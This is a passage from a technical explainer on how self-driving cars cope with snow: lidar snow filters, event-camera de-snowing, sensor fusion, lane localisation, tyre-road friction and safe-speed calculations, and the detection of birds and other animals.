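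| Gull facing the car | 40 m | 2, 14 cm apart | 0.12 | 42 cm | 1 | Deletes | Keeps |
| Crow facing the car | 40 m | 2, 14 cm apart | 0.03 | 42 cm | 1 | Deletes | Deletes |

DROR deletes both birds because they are so small that each point has only one neighbour, and the filter requires two. LIOR keeps the gull, which passes on brightness alone, but deletes the crow, which is both dark and small. Both filters fail to remove a clump of snow 5 metres in front of the bumper. Lowering the minimum to one neighbour would keep both birds, but also every pair of snowflakes that happened to be close together.

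Brightness distinguishes snow from other objects less reliably than the table suggests. Wang, You and colleagues (2022), in *A Scalable and Accurate De-Snowing Algorithm for LiDAR Point Clouds in Winter*, sorted the points in three samples of WADS, the Michigan data, by intensity. About 99% of the falling-snow points were below 0.1, but so were 86% of the points unrelated to snow. Deleting every point below 0.1 would therefore remove most of the street if the second step did not restore it.

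Autoware, a free driving system that many research groups use, has a filter of this kind for noise such as insects and rain. By default, it keeps a point only if it has at least five neighbours within 20 centimetres (Autoware, *radius search 2d outlier filter*), so it would delete both birds in the example and the three points on the tyre. Filters can also delete larger objects if they are thin. In *IDSOR*, Yan and Bengtsson (2026) added simulated heavy rain to a scan of a Swedish railway crossing. The vehicle and the three pedestrians remained after filtering, but DSOR deleted the signal towers entirely and DROR deleted parts of them.

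Researchers score filters by precision, the share of deleted points that really were snow, and recall, the share of the snow that the filter deleted. The published scores for the same filters differ widely:

| Test (precision / recall, %) | DROR | DSOR | LIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, WADS | 72 / 92 | 65 / 96 | – |
| Yan and Bengtsson, WADS | 87 / 87 | 83 / 93 | – |
| Park and Shim, WADS | 76 / 75 | – | 83 / 91 |
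| Cao and colleagues, Beijing | 48 / 64 | 75 / 60 | – |

Much of the difference probably comes from the settings and the choice of scans. Wang and colleagues' filter, which combines distance and intensity, reached 70% precision in their test. Yan and Bengtsson tuned every other filter in their comparison but ran this one with its recommended settings, and it reached 47%. Their own filter scored 91% and 93%, on a single sequence. It applies a stricter test to dim points at ranges where snow echoes are common. In their simulations, those echoes came from about 5 metres away on average, so the filter should be more likely to remove a crow near the bumper than a white gull.

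DROR is also slow. It took 0.7 seconds per scan in Beijing and 3.5 seconds in Park and Shim's test. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 49 metres in 3.5 seconds. Cao and colleagues recommend DSOR for driving, but at 0.13 seconds per scan it was still too slow for their lidar, which produced a scan every 0.1 seconds.

Deleting points is worth the risk only if it helps detection, and Yang and Bos found that it did in the Michigan snow but hardly at all in the Canadian data. A safer design would mark suspect points and wait for the next scan, when a snowflake would have moved but a gull standing in the road would still be there.

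### A filter that labels its own training data

A neural network can learn a subtler rule than a fixed threshold, but it normally needs people to label thousands of points in every scan as snow or not snow. Park and Shim's LIORNet avoids this by generating its own labels, known as pseudo-labels, from physical rules:

1. Points with an intensity below a threshold, within the 71 metres at which the lidar could in theory detect snow, become candidates.
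2. A candidate with a reflectivity above zero counts as an object.
3. So does a candidate on an edge in the depth picture, such as the side of a pole.
4. So does a candidate in a dense cluster.

The remaining candidates become the snow labels. The network receives each scan as an image of range, intensity and reflectivity, and learns to reproduce the labels. Training also penalizes the network for marking snow in physically impossible places, such as below the ground. The edge rule matters most. Without it, precision fell from 67% to 20% and recall from 92% to 68%.

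Park and Shim trained LIORNet only on the WADS dataset. Their best version removed 92% of the falling snow and took 23 milliseconds per scan, which is fast enough for any common lidar. But its precision was 67%, so a third of the points it deleted belonged to real objects rather than snow. At those average rates, LIORNet would delete about 9,200 snow points and 4,500 real points from a scan containing 10,000 snow points. The older LIOR would delete about 9,100 snow points and only 1,900 real points, but it took nine times as long.

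Park and Shim argue that recall matters more than precision, because snow makes up at most about 15% of a scan and the important structures remain visible. They favour a combined score called F5, which treats recall as five times as important as precision. LIORNet scores slightly higher than LIOR on F5 (0.913 to 0.905), but lower when the two measures are weighted equally (0.777 to 0.866). (In their conclusion, they credit LIORNet with better precision and lower recall, the reverse of their results.) Their argument is fair for walls and road edges, which return enough points to lose some, but not for a bird that returns only two.

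LIORNet's main advantage may be that it transfers better to other lidars. On snow scans from South Korea, Sweden and Denmark, DROR deleted most of the valid points and LIOR left the snow in, because their settings did not suit the lidars. LIORNet did better, though it sometimes deleted roadside leaves, and Park and Shim judged the results by eye. They also warn that LIORNet depends on the quality of its pseudo-labels. If the labelling rules mark a crow as snow, the network will probably learn to do the same.

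### Removing flakes from camera pictures

Software that removes falling snow from a single photograph has to guess what was behind each flake. In *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving*, Muglikar, Messikommer and colleagues (2025) reduce the guesswork by adding an event camera. Each of its pixels works independently and reports an event whenever the brightness changes by more than a set amount, recording the time to within a few millionths of a second.

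A flake usually brightens a pixel as it arrives and darkens it as it leaves, so it draws a streak through the record of events. The events can also be used to calculate the brightness of the hidden background. If the flake has a brightness of 200 and its arrival caused five upward steps of 20 each, the background was at 100. On a moving car, the background shifts while the flake covers it, so the software has to follow the streak from pixel to pixel. Muglikar and colleagues trained a neural network to do this and to estimate how likely each pixel is to be covered. Where that likelihood is low, the network leaves the original picture largely unchanged.

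To train the network, the team needed the same scene with and without snow, so they filmed real snowfall against a black screen and laid it over Swiss driving footage. This produced 1,000 pairs of pictures for training and 470 for testing. Snow covered between 13% and 22% of most pictures. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises by 10 decibels for every tenfold drop in squared error. The network reached 31.8 decibels, against 25.1 for the best method that used pictures alone, so its squared error was less than a quarter as large.

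The network did less well on snow it had not trained on. When the team slid a camera past a printed street scene while a snow machine ran, it scored 24.2 decibels, compared with 25.2 for Restormer, a general picture-restoration network. Muglikar and colleagues say that Restormer left more of the snow in place and that the measure gives higher scores to smooth pictures. Their explanation has some support, because software that estimates motion made errors about half as large on their network's pictures as on Restormer's. They had no clean version of the real drives in snow to compare with, so they judged those results by eye. Flickering street lamps and moving windscreen wipers caused errors.

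Event cameras also record little from flat, even surfaces, which snow-covered roads often are. The network may also mistake birds for snow. A white gull flying past is a bright object crossing a darker background, much like a large flake, so an engineer should check that the network does not remove it from the image.

### Combining sensors that fail in different ways

Since snow hurts cameras and lidar more than radar, a car with all three can rely more on whichever still works. The basic method, for two measurements of the same distance, is to weight each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty:

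x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

On a clear day, the lidar might measure 40.0 metres to the car ahead, with an uncertainty of 0.1 metres, and the radar 40.6 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.3. The lidar gets 90% of the weight, so the combined estimate is 40.1 metres. In heavy snow, flakes pull the lidar's measurement down to 36 metres. If the software raises the lidar's uncertainty to 1 metre, the radar gets most of the weight and the estimate is 40.2 metres. If it leaves the uncertainty at 0.1, the estimate is 36.5. Combining sensors therefore helps in snow only if the uncertainty assigned to each one reflects its current accuracy.

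Modern systems mostly learn the weighting from examples. A network processes each sensor's data separately, merges the results partway through, and is adjusted until its boxes match the labels. Waslander told Changing Lanes that in an experiment on night driving, his group replaced the camera pictures with plain black ones. Detection improved, because the network quickly learned to ignore the camera and use the lidar. It learned this more slowly with the real night pictures, because headlights and similar details still provided some information. Snowy pictures probably cause a similar problem, because they are poor but rarely useless. Waslander's group also trains networks to report an uncertainty for every dimension of a box, including its position and length, which shows engineers what the network could not detect clearly.

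In Muglikar and colleagues' tests, the results depended a lot on how the data was combined. Ordinary pictures alone scored 25.1 decibels and event data alone scored 17.3. Feeding both straight into the same network gave 29.1, so the event data helped even though it scored poorly on its own. The full design, which first extracts the streaks and then decides pixel by pixel how far to trust the picture, scored 31.8. These tests used the composite snow, and the scores measure picture quality, not how well the system finds cars.

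Filtering the lidar points before detection can remove small objects along with the snow. *Snow-CLOCs*, a detector that combines camera and lidar for snowy conditions, runs DROR on the lidar points before searching them for objects. If DROR deletes a bird, only the camera can still detect it. If the software also suppresses ghost points by requiring two sensors to detect an obstacle before reporting it, it will miss the bird. But if it reacted to anything that one sensor detected, the car would brake for snow.

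### The case for cameras alone

Tesla uses only cameras. According to Changing Lanes, the company reasons that people drive using vision alone, so machines should be able to as well, and that other sensors are redundant and would make the car too expensive to sell. Waslander estimated in early 2025 that Waymo's sensors, computers and installation cost $40,000 to $60,000 a car, and Tesla's hardware $5,000 to $10,000. He agrees that a camera-only car could work in snow, and thinks its lower cost would let it dominate the market if it matched and then outperformed human drivers. The wipers and demister also help clear the view of a camera behind the windscreen, but not of those at the sides and rear.

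Waslander's main objection to relying on cameras alone is that it will take longer to get working. The software has to infer distance from how objects look, and snow changes how they look. When flakes or glare spoil the image, the car has no independent sensor to fall back on. The comparison with human drivers is also weaker than it sounds, because current car cameras are less sharp than the human eye and Waslander thinks people still have more common sense about what will happen next. Even so, he estimates that people are 50% to 100% more likely to have an accident on a bad-weather day, so merely matching them in snow would not be a high standard. Falling lidar prices are also weakening the cost argument for using only cameras.

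The evidence about snow alone favors the objectors, because falling snow affects cameras most and radar least. Whether the extra safety is worth the price depends partly on how often the car has to drive in snow.

### Finding a lane under the snow

A typical lane is about 3.5 metres wide and a car about 1.8, which leaves 85 centimetres on each side. A car that can no longer detect the lane markings needs to know its sideways position to within that distance or better.

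The car can start with satellite positioning, though ordinary receivers can be several metres out. Correction signals can reduce the error to centimetres under open sky, but tall buildings block and reflect the signals. Between good fixes, the car can track its own movement using wheel rotation and inertial sensors. However, wheelspin on ice makes it overestimate the distance travelled, and a one-degree heading error puts it 87 centimetres off line after 50 metres, which uses up the whole margin.

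The car can also estimate its movement by comparing successive lidar scans. *Generalizing Unsupervised Lidar Odometry Model from Normal to Snowy Weather Conditions* (2025) does this after deleting the dim points, which removes most of the snowflakes. The filter can delete a gull too, but this does not affect the motion estimate much because most of the information comes from walls and poles. A car can therefore filter more heavily when estimating its motion than when looking for obstacles.

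**Map matching** compares the current scan with a detailed 3D map from an earlier survey. The software tries the scan at many positions on the map and picks the position where the two match best. This requires an up-to-date map and enough features that snow does not cover or move. Some maps also record how brightly the road surface and its paint reflect the lidar's light, but snow hides both.

Snowbanks cause a subtler error, because they look like part of the street. Suppose a car is in the middle of its lane and the map puts the kerb 2 metres to the right of the car's centre line, but a plough has left a snowbank only 1 metre away on that side. If the software matches the bank to the kerb on the map, it will place the car 1 metre too far to the right and steer it 1 metre left, over the road's centre line. Other features can correct this error. If two housefronts and a lamp post all give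 the true position, averaging the four estimates still leaves the car 25 centimetres out, while discarding the outlier removes the error. Giving more weight to features higher than any snowbank also helps. Map matching fails when snowbanks line both sides of an open road with few buildings or poles, because most of what the lidar detects then doesn't match the map.

**Following tyre tracks** needs no map. Earlier vehicles leave dark strips that a camera can detect, or ruts deep enough for a lidar to measure. The method needs recent traffic and a visible difference between the ruts and the rest of the road, so it fails on quiet streets, in fresh snow, and after a plough has scraped the snow flat. Tracks also fork at junctions and lead into driveways.

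Tyre tracks show where people are actually driving, which matters because drivers often abandon the marked lanes in snow. Two lanes may become one, well away from the painted lines. A car that located the buried lane perfectly could end up in deep snow beside the ruts, or partly in the path of traffic using them. Waymo says its system draws inferences from other road users and adapts to blocked roads. A car could sensibly use the map to establish which road it is on and which side belongs to oncoming traffic, and use the tracks to choose a line within those limits.

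**Ground-penetrating radar** can locate a car by what lies under the road. Antennas under the car send low-frequency radio pulses into the ground and record the echoes from soil layers, pipes, stones and roots. The echoes form a pattern that differs from place to place but stays much the same from summer to winter. The car finds its position by matching this pattern to one recorded on an earlier drive. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have steered test cars this way. Dry snow barely affects the pulses, and roadside snowbanks do not change the ground under the lane.

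The method needs special antennas and an earlier survey of every lane the car will use. Roadworks that dig up the ground make the survey out of date, and wet soil or salty slush absorbs the signal. The method also gives only the car's position, to within centimetres, so the car still needs another way to get past snow that a plough has left across the lane.

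## Measuring grip and choosing a speed at which the car can still stop

Once a car has located its lane, it must choose a speed at which it can stop for anything in the way. That speed depends on how far ahead the sensors can reliably detect an obstacle and how much grip the tyres have for braking. Grip is harder to measure than detection range, because a car gets little information about it until the tyres start to slip.

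### How much grip a winter road offers

Lex (2015), in *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation*, defines a tyre's maximum friction coefficient, μ, as the largest horizontal force the tyre can get from the road, divided by the vertical load on the tyre. On a road with μ = 0.2, a tyre carrying 4,000 newtons can produce at most 800 newtons for braking and steering combined.

A heavier car needs more force to stop, but its tyres also press down harder, so mass has almost no effect on how quickly it can stop. The greatest possible deceleration is μ × g, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. According to National Academies Press' *Primer on Friction*, engineers often measure μ by braking a test vehicle hard and dividing its deceleration by g.

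HPWizard's online reference table, *Tire friction and rolling resistance coefficients*, lists friction coefficients of 0.8 to 0.9 for dry asphalt and concrete and 0.5 to 0.7 for wet asphalt. Rain roughly halves the dry value, to about 0.5, according to *A simulation based large bus side slip and rollover threshold study*.

Grip varies far more on winter surfaces. In *A Method for Obtaining Reference Friction Values*, Hjort, Bruzelius and colleagues (2024) towed a friction-measuring trailer over test tracks in northern Sweden and recorded friction values of 0.28 to 0.44 on packed snow and 0.05 to 0.45 on ice. The range on ice is so wide partly because the team had roughened some of the ice with studded tyres and frost had formed on one track.

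These snow values may be too high for ordinary roads, where the snow is usually softer than on a prepared track. HPWizard lists only 0.20 for hard-packed snow. However, the trailer gave lower readings on packed snow than the team's test car did. For ice, the usual figure is 0.10, but *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996) reports large differences between tyres, temperatures and braking systems. Correctly identifying ice therefore gives only a rough estimate of the car's grip.

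### From grip to stopping distance

A car covers some distance before it starts to brake, while the software detects the obstacle and the brakes build up pressure. At speed v and with a delay of t seconds, that distance is v × t. The brakes then have to remove the car's kinetic energy, ½mv². The largest braking force is μmg, so over a distance d it removes μmgd. Setting the two equal gives d = v²/(2μg), and the whole stopping distance is

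v × t + v²/(2μg)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, braking takes about 12 metres at μ = 0.8 and about 49 metres at μ = 0.2. A delay of half a second adds 7 metres to both. The published friction values give these braking distances:

| Surface | Friction coefficient | Braking distance from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.8–0.9 | 11–12 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5–0.7 | 14–20 m |
| Packed snow (test track) | 0.28–0.44 | 22–35 m |
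| Ice (test track) | 0.05–0.45 | 22–197 m |

A self-driving car needs to solve the problem the other way round. It knows how far it can see, D, and needs the highest speed at which it can stop within that distance:

v = μg × (√(t² + 2D/(μg)) − t)

With 30 metres of reliable detection range, μ = 0.2 and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the answer is 9.9 metres per second, or about 36 km/h. On a dry road with μ = 0.8, it would be 65 km/h. The table gives the highest safe speed for other combinations, with the same delay:

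| Detection range | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.4 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 97 km/h | 71 km/h | 52 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 30 m | 65 km/h | 49 km/h | 36 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 15 m | 43 km/h | 33 km/h | 24 km/h | 18 km/h |

Halving either the range or the grip lowers the safe speed by roughly 25% to 35%, and halving both cuts it exactly in half. A snowstorm usually reduces both, since the flakes that shorten the sensors' range also settle on the road. A car that could safely drive at 97 km/h with 60 metres of range on dry asphalt has to slow to 24 km/h if both range and grip fall to a quarter of what they were.

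The formula assumes a level road and a stationary obstacle. A 5% downhill slope reduces the effective μ by about 0.05. At μ = 0.2, this lengthens the braking distance from 49 to 66 metres for a car travelling at 50 km/h. The μ used should also be a value the brakes can achieve. Anti-lock brakes (ABS), which release and reapply the brakes to keep the wheels turning, reached about 85% of the tyre's peak grip on hard-packed snow in data that Hjort and colleagues analysed.

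Many cars today do not adjust for grip. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, write that to avoid false alarms, automatic emergency braking systems assume a dry road when calculating when to act. If such a system started braking a car 12 metres from an obstacle at 50 km/h, the car would still hit it at 43 km/h on a road with μ = 0.2.

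### Judging the surface before the tyres slip

Some sensors can identify water, ice and snow from a distance because each reflects a different share of infrared light at certain wavelengths. *Current Non-Contact Road Surface Condition Detection Schemes and Technical Challenges* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a Swedish system that compared reflections at 1,310 and 1,550 nanometres and was more than 90% accurate. Companies sell infrared sensors for vehicles, but the technique may give little warning. Another system in the review worked at 3 to 5 metres, and a car at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in about a third of a second.

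Cameras see farther and are already on the car. A neural network can estimate from an image how likely each type of surface is, and the software can then average the surfaces' typical friction values, weighted by those probabilities. *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing via Attention-Based Priors* (2026) uses this method for racing cars. Suppose the network gives a 60% chance of snow with μ = 0.3, 30% of ice with μ = 0.1 and 10% of wet asphalt with μ = 0.5. The average is 0.26, which would allow 40 km/h with 30 metres of range. If the surface were ice, the car would need 69 metres to stop. A planner that uses only the average can therefore choose a dangerous speed even when the network's probabilities are right.

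Other networks estimate friction directly. Ojala and Alamikkotervo (2024), in *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features*, trained and tested one on 48,791 pictures from roadside cameras in Finland. Its average error was equivalent to about 0.11 in μ. They measured it against optical sensors, which themselves estimate grip from the water, snow and ice on the road, so the error against a real tyre could be larger. *Multi-sensor Fusion Road Friction Coefficient Estimation During Steering with Lyapunov Method* states that sensing the surface gives only a rough range for friction because grip also depends on the tyres and the vehicle.

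Cameras also struggle in the dark, and thin clear ice can look like damp asphalt. Zhu, an outside expert interviewed by the Denver newspaper Westword, calls black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". She says that human drivers often expect ice on bridges and in shade, while current self-driving cars lack that intuition and may react only once they slip. Engineers could partly make up for this by marking bridges and shaded stretches on the car's map and assuming less grip there when weather stations report freezing road temperatures.

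A car can also use measurements from vehicles that have already driven the same road. The Aurora program's *Assessment of Connected Vehicle Friction Measurement Data* (2024) describes trials in Colorado, Pennsylvania and Utah that used data from ordinary cars running software by NIRA Dynamics. Each car reports a lower and an upper bound for friction. Every 10 minutes, the system pools the reports for each 75-foot (23-metre) section of road and keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. If three cars report 0.15 to 0.60, 0.20 to 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.90, the pooled range is 0.25 to 0.35.

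The assessment, written by NIRA's own staff, found that the data could detect slippery stretches during snowstorms, but it lists loss of coverage during low-friction events among the project's challenges. Even with good coverage, the data can be wrong for a car driving outside other cars' wheel tracks, where the surface may be quite different.

### Measuring grip through the tyres

A braked tyre turns slightly more slowly than it would if it were rolling freely. The slip ratio is the difference between the car's speed and the wheel's speed, divided by the car's speed, so a wheel turning at 45 km/h on a car doing 50 km/h has a slip of 10%. Harder braking increases both slip and braking force until the force peaks, usually at roughly 10% to 20% slip. Hjort and colleagues found that beyond the peak, grip stayed fairly level on snow but dropped significantly on ice.

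The height of that peak is the friction coefficient, μ, and a car driving normally stays well below it. If a car slows at 1 metre per second squared without slipping, this shows only that μ is at least 0.1. To find the limit, the car can brake firmly for a moment on a straight, empty stretch. If the wheels begin to slip at 2 metres per second squared, μ is about 0.2. The result applies only to that patch of road. Hjort and colleagues consider full braking tests usually impossible on real roads because of bends and traffic safety.

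Hariharan and colleagues tried to detect slippery roads without hard braking. They recorded about 10 hours of driving on snow and ice and 20 hours on dry or damp roads in an electric car with winter tyres. The driving was mostly gentle. One model used four seconds of wheel-speed and acceleration data at a time and detected 92% of the slippery samples. A neural network that used two seconds of data from 13 signals detected 89%. Both models misclassified 2% or less of the dry and damp samples as snow or ice.

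These scores are probably too high. The samples overlapped in time, so nearly identical pieces of one drive could be in both the training and the test data. The researchers left out wet roads and slush and did not measure error rates on separate drives. The models also took about 3 seconds to give a stable answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres. They could help a car adjust its speed on a long snowy road, but they would be too slow for a single patch of ice.

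Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, estimates friction after a drive has ended. His method, FrictionMap, has three stages:

1. It reconstructs the car's motion and tyre forces from recorded sensor data, using measurements from both before and after each moment.
2. It keeps only moments when the tyres slipped by more than 15%, and takes the five highest friction values from each 20 metres of road.
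3. It fits a smooth curve through those values to fill the gaps, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

In a simulated drive, FrictionMap had an average error of 0.050. Eight versions of common methods that work during the drive had errors between 0.103 and 0.288. The better ones ignored the tyre data whenever slip was too small to measure reliably. FrictionMap's result can't help the car that made the recording, but it could go into a shared map for cars that follow. The simulated car accelerated, braked and steered sharply, so its tyres often reached their limit. Ojala expects worse results from ordinary driving.

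### What an error does to the safe speed

Suppose the true μ is 0.20 and the car has 30 metres of detection range and a half-second delay. Errors of 0.05 and 0.10, close to those of FrictionMap and the best method that works during the drive, would have these effects:

| Estimated μ | Speed the car chooses | Distance it needs to stop | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 26 km/h | 17 m | Stops in time |
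| 0.15 | 31 km/h | 24 m | Stops in time |
| 0.20 | 36 km/h | 30 m | Just stops |
| 0.25 | 39 km/h | 36 m | 18 km/h |
| 0.30 | 43 km/h | 42 m | 25 km/h |

Overestimating grip can cause a collision, whereas underestimating it by the same amount only makes the trip slightly longer, so the car should use a value near the bottom of the plausible range. This requires a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, which Ojala and Seppänen (2023), in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation*, added to a friction estimate from a windscreen camera. If the estimate is 0.25 and the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.35, the car would drive at 31 km/h instead of 39.

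If the interval is very wide, this caution makes the car slower than it needs to be. A car that always allowed for μ = 0.05 would drive at 19 km/h with 30 metres of range, even on snow where 40 km/h would be safe, and other drivers might try to overtake it.

### Braking and steering with the same grip

A tyre's total horizontal force can't exceed its grip, whichever way the force points. Engineers draw this limit as a friction circle. If the car brakes at aₓ and corners at aᵧ, then √(aₓ² + aᵧ²) must stay below μg. This assumes grip is equal in all directions, which is only approximately true of real tyres.

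At μ = 0.2, the limit for braking and cornering combined is 1.96 metres per second squared. A car at 30 km/h on a bend with a radius of 50 metres uses 1.39 of that to stay on its path. That leaves about 1.39 for braking, because the two forces combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. If braking stayed at that level, the car would need 25 metres to stop, compared with 18 on a straight road. At 36 km/h, it would need slightly more grip than the road offers just to follow the bend. The planner therefore has to slow the car before the bend to the lower of the speeds allowed by cornering and by stopping distance.

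Hard braking can use up the grip the car needs to steer. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead even if they are turned. If the rear wheels lose grip first, the car can spin. Snow often lies unevenly, so one side of the car may be on ice and the other on bare asphalt. The braking force is then stronger on the asphalt and pulls the car toward that side. ABS and stability control reduce these risks, but they can't make the road less slippery.

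Steering around an obstacle sometimes takes less distance than stopping. With μ = 0.2, moving 2 metres sideways takes at least 2 seconds. At 50 km/h the car travels 28 metres in that time, whereas braking to a stop takes 49 metres. At 20 km/h, braking takes 8 metres and swerving takes 11. The swerve uses all the grip for steering and needs empty space beside the obstacle, so a planner has to check the next lane before it releases the brakes.

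The car behind may also be unable to stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 36 km/h, and the self-driving car has good winter tyres and brakes with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.3. It stops in 17 metres. A driver behind with worn tyres, μ = 0.2 and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs 40 metres, so they collide unless they started at least about 24 metres apart. If the self-driving car slowed at 1 metre per second squared instead, the gap would shrink by only about 2 metres.

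Braking this gently takes more distance. With 30 metres of range, the car would have to drive at 26 km/h instead of 36 to stop that gently. Ojala and Alamikkotervo suggest that roadside systems tell drivers on slippery roads to slow down and avoid sharp braking, and the same advice suits a planner. The planner should brake hard only in emergencies, because braking hard for a false positive on snow can cause a rear-end collision.

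### Waymo's account of its own system

Waymo says its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that the car uses what it "sees (and feels)" to adjust its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. Each car also shares information about conditions with the rest of the fleet in its city. Waymo uses closed courses to test how the system responds when the car loses traction on ice, and simulation to test rarer events.

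This combination makes sense because the cameras can give an early estimate, the tyres can correct it, and other cars can pass on a warning. But Waymo's account doesn't include error rates for recognising surfaces, friction estimates or stopping distances, so outsiders can't judge how much margin the cars leave.

In September 2026 Waymo announced its first public driverless rides in Denver (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). Denver gets about 56 inches (1.4 metres) of snow a year, and Waymo did not say whether the cars would drive in it, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

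## Detecting birds and other animals, and objects the software cannot name

A safe speed only helps if the car detects what is in its way, and animals are unusually hard to detect. They are small, move quickly, change shape and rarely appear in training data. Some also stand in groups that the software mistakes for one large object.

### Why a fixed list of categories fails

Engineers choose a detector's categories before they train it. A common design gives each object a raw score for every category, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose the only categories are pedestrian, car and bicycle, and a heron in the road gets raw scores of 2, 1 and 0.5. The usual conversion raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which makes the heron 63% pedestrian, 23% car and 14% bicycle, with no option for "none of these". Most detectors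 also have a background category for things they should ignore, and if the detector assigns the heron to it, it leaves the heron off its list of objects.

Adding an animal category helps only if the detector has enough examples to learn from. The sample of snowy Canadian data described earlier had only three labelled animals, so a detector could treat all of them as background with almost no effect on its training score. A single "animal" category also has to cover animals as different as sparrows and moose.

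The small size of many animals makes this worse. If a camera's picture is 1,600 pixels wide and covers 70 degrees, a pedestrian 50 metres away is about 39 pixels tall and a cat about 6. Some detectors shrink the picture to save time, and halving its width and height leaves the cat about 3 pixels tall. Small errors also matter more on small objects. Testers usually score a predicted box by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover, and 0.5 is a common cut-off for counting a detection as correct. A box 2 pixels too far to one side scores 0.91 on a car 41 pixels wide, but only 0.5 on a cat 6 pixels wide.

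Animals also change shape far more than cars do. A gull facing the camera is perhaps 15 centimetres wide with its wings folded and more than a metre wide with them spread. And animals start moving with little warning. A cat sitting on the kerb can be 2.5 metres into the road half a second later if it runs at 5 metres per second.

### Volvo and the kangaroos

Volvo had a similar problem with shapes in Australia. Its 2017 S90 and XC90 models had a Large Animal Detection system developed in Sweden, where large animals on the road include moose. The camera compared shapes with a database of animals and a radar measured the distance, according to *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (The Truth About Cars, 2017). Just Auto reported that Volvo had been testing self-driving XC90s in a nature reserve in the Australian Capital Territory since late 2015. There, a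 kangaroo in mid-hop looked farther away than it was, then closer when it landed. Gizmodo Australia quoted David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, as saying that a kangaroo also has a different shape when it sits, stands and moves.

The distance error comes from using the ground as a reference. If a camera is h metres above a level road and an animal's feet are on the road, the software can work out the distance from how far below the horizon the feet appear. If the feet are actually z metres up in the air, an animal at distance D appears to be at

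D × h / (h − z)

If the camera is 1.3 metres above the ground and the kangaroo is 30 metres away, a hop of 60 centimetres makes the kangaroo appear to be 56 metres away. It comes down in about a third of a second, so it appears to rush towards the car at more than 250 km/h. The Drive explained that the Swedish tests had not revealed this weakness because moose keep their feet near the ground.

If the radar was also measuring distance, a hop alone should not have caused the error. Perhaps the software could no longer match the radar echo to the animal in the picture, but this isn't clear from Pickett's published remarks. According to BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*, he said the problem would not delay driverless cars in Australia, and Volvo expected to find a technical solution. The article also cites a motoring association's figure that kangaroos account for 80% of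 the country's animal collisions, so Volvo had good reason to solve the problem.

Lidar avoids this error because it measures distance directly. A car that relies only on cameras can use other clues, such as how the animal's apparent size changes from one picture to the next.

### How a flock becomes one object

Boston's gulls were a problem partly because a flock looked like one big object. This can happen when software groups nearby lidar points. If 12 gulls stand in a row across the road, 40 centimetres apart, and the software joins any points less than 50 centimetres apart, it reports one object about 4.4 metres wide, more than the length of many small cars.

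Birds leaving the row can also cause errors. If the two in the middle fly off, they leave a gap of 1.2 metres and the object splits in two. The centre of the original object was 2.2 metres from the left end of the row, and the centre of the new right-hand object is 3.6 metres from it. If the tracking software matches this new object to the old one, it will calculate that something as wide as a car has moved 1.4 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, a speed of 50 km/h, although the remaining gulls have not moved.

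Camera detectors tend to make the opposite mistake and miss individual birds in a tight flock. They often draw several boxes around the same object, so a clean-up step deletes any box that overlaps a stronger one too much. When gulls fly close together, their boxes overlap too, and this step can delete real birds as duplicates. Allowing more overlap keeps the gulls but also lets through duplicate boxes for pedestrians and cars.

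### Finding an obstacle without naming it

A car can avoid something without knowing what it is, so engineers add software that does not depend on the list of categories.

**Class-free clustering** is the simplest kind, and it needs only lidar:

1. Remove the points that lie on the road surface.
2. Join the remaining points that are closer together than a set distance.
3. Draw a box around each group.
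4. Follow each box from scan to scan to estimate its speed.

It typically errs by merging neighbouring objects, as with the gulls, or by splitting one object into several. It can also miss low objects. If the first step removes everything within 20 centimetres of the road, to allow for bumps and slopes, it also removes most of a cat. The lidar beams may also miss the cat entirely. If they are 1.3 degrees apart vertically, the gap between them is 68 centimetres at 30 metres, so a cat 25 centimetres tall can fit between two beams. At 10 metres the gap is 23 centimetres, less than the cat's height. Snow clutter can hide whole cars, as in the Michigan scan described earlier.

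**Occupancy grids** divide the space around the car into cells and estimate how likely each one is to contain something. A lidar beam that ends in a cell (a hit) raises that cell's probability, and a beam that passes through lowers it. For example, the software can start every cell at even odds (50%), multiply the odds by 7/3 for each hit and by 2/3 for each pass, and treat a cell as filled when its probability exceeds 80%.

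If a solid object returns an echo in every scan, its cell reaches 70% after one scan and 84% after two, so the car reacts within about a fifth of a second. A snowflake that returns one echo and then none for three scans leaves its cell at 41%. This is much better than deleting suspect points, because the evidence builds up over time. But a small bird might return an echo only in every other scan. Its cell then takes five scans, or half a second, to pass 80%, and at 50 km/h the car travels about 7 metres in that time.

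Newer systems train neural networks to fill in the grid from camera images, including parts of an object that the cameras can't see. With either method, cell size limits how much detail the grid can show, and a row of filled cells could be a wall or a flock of birds. The software has to treat cells hidden behind a parked van as unknown, like the area a blocked sensor would normally cover.

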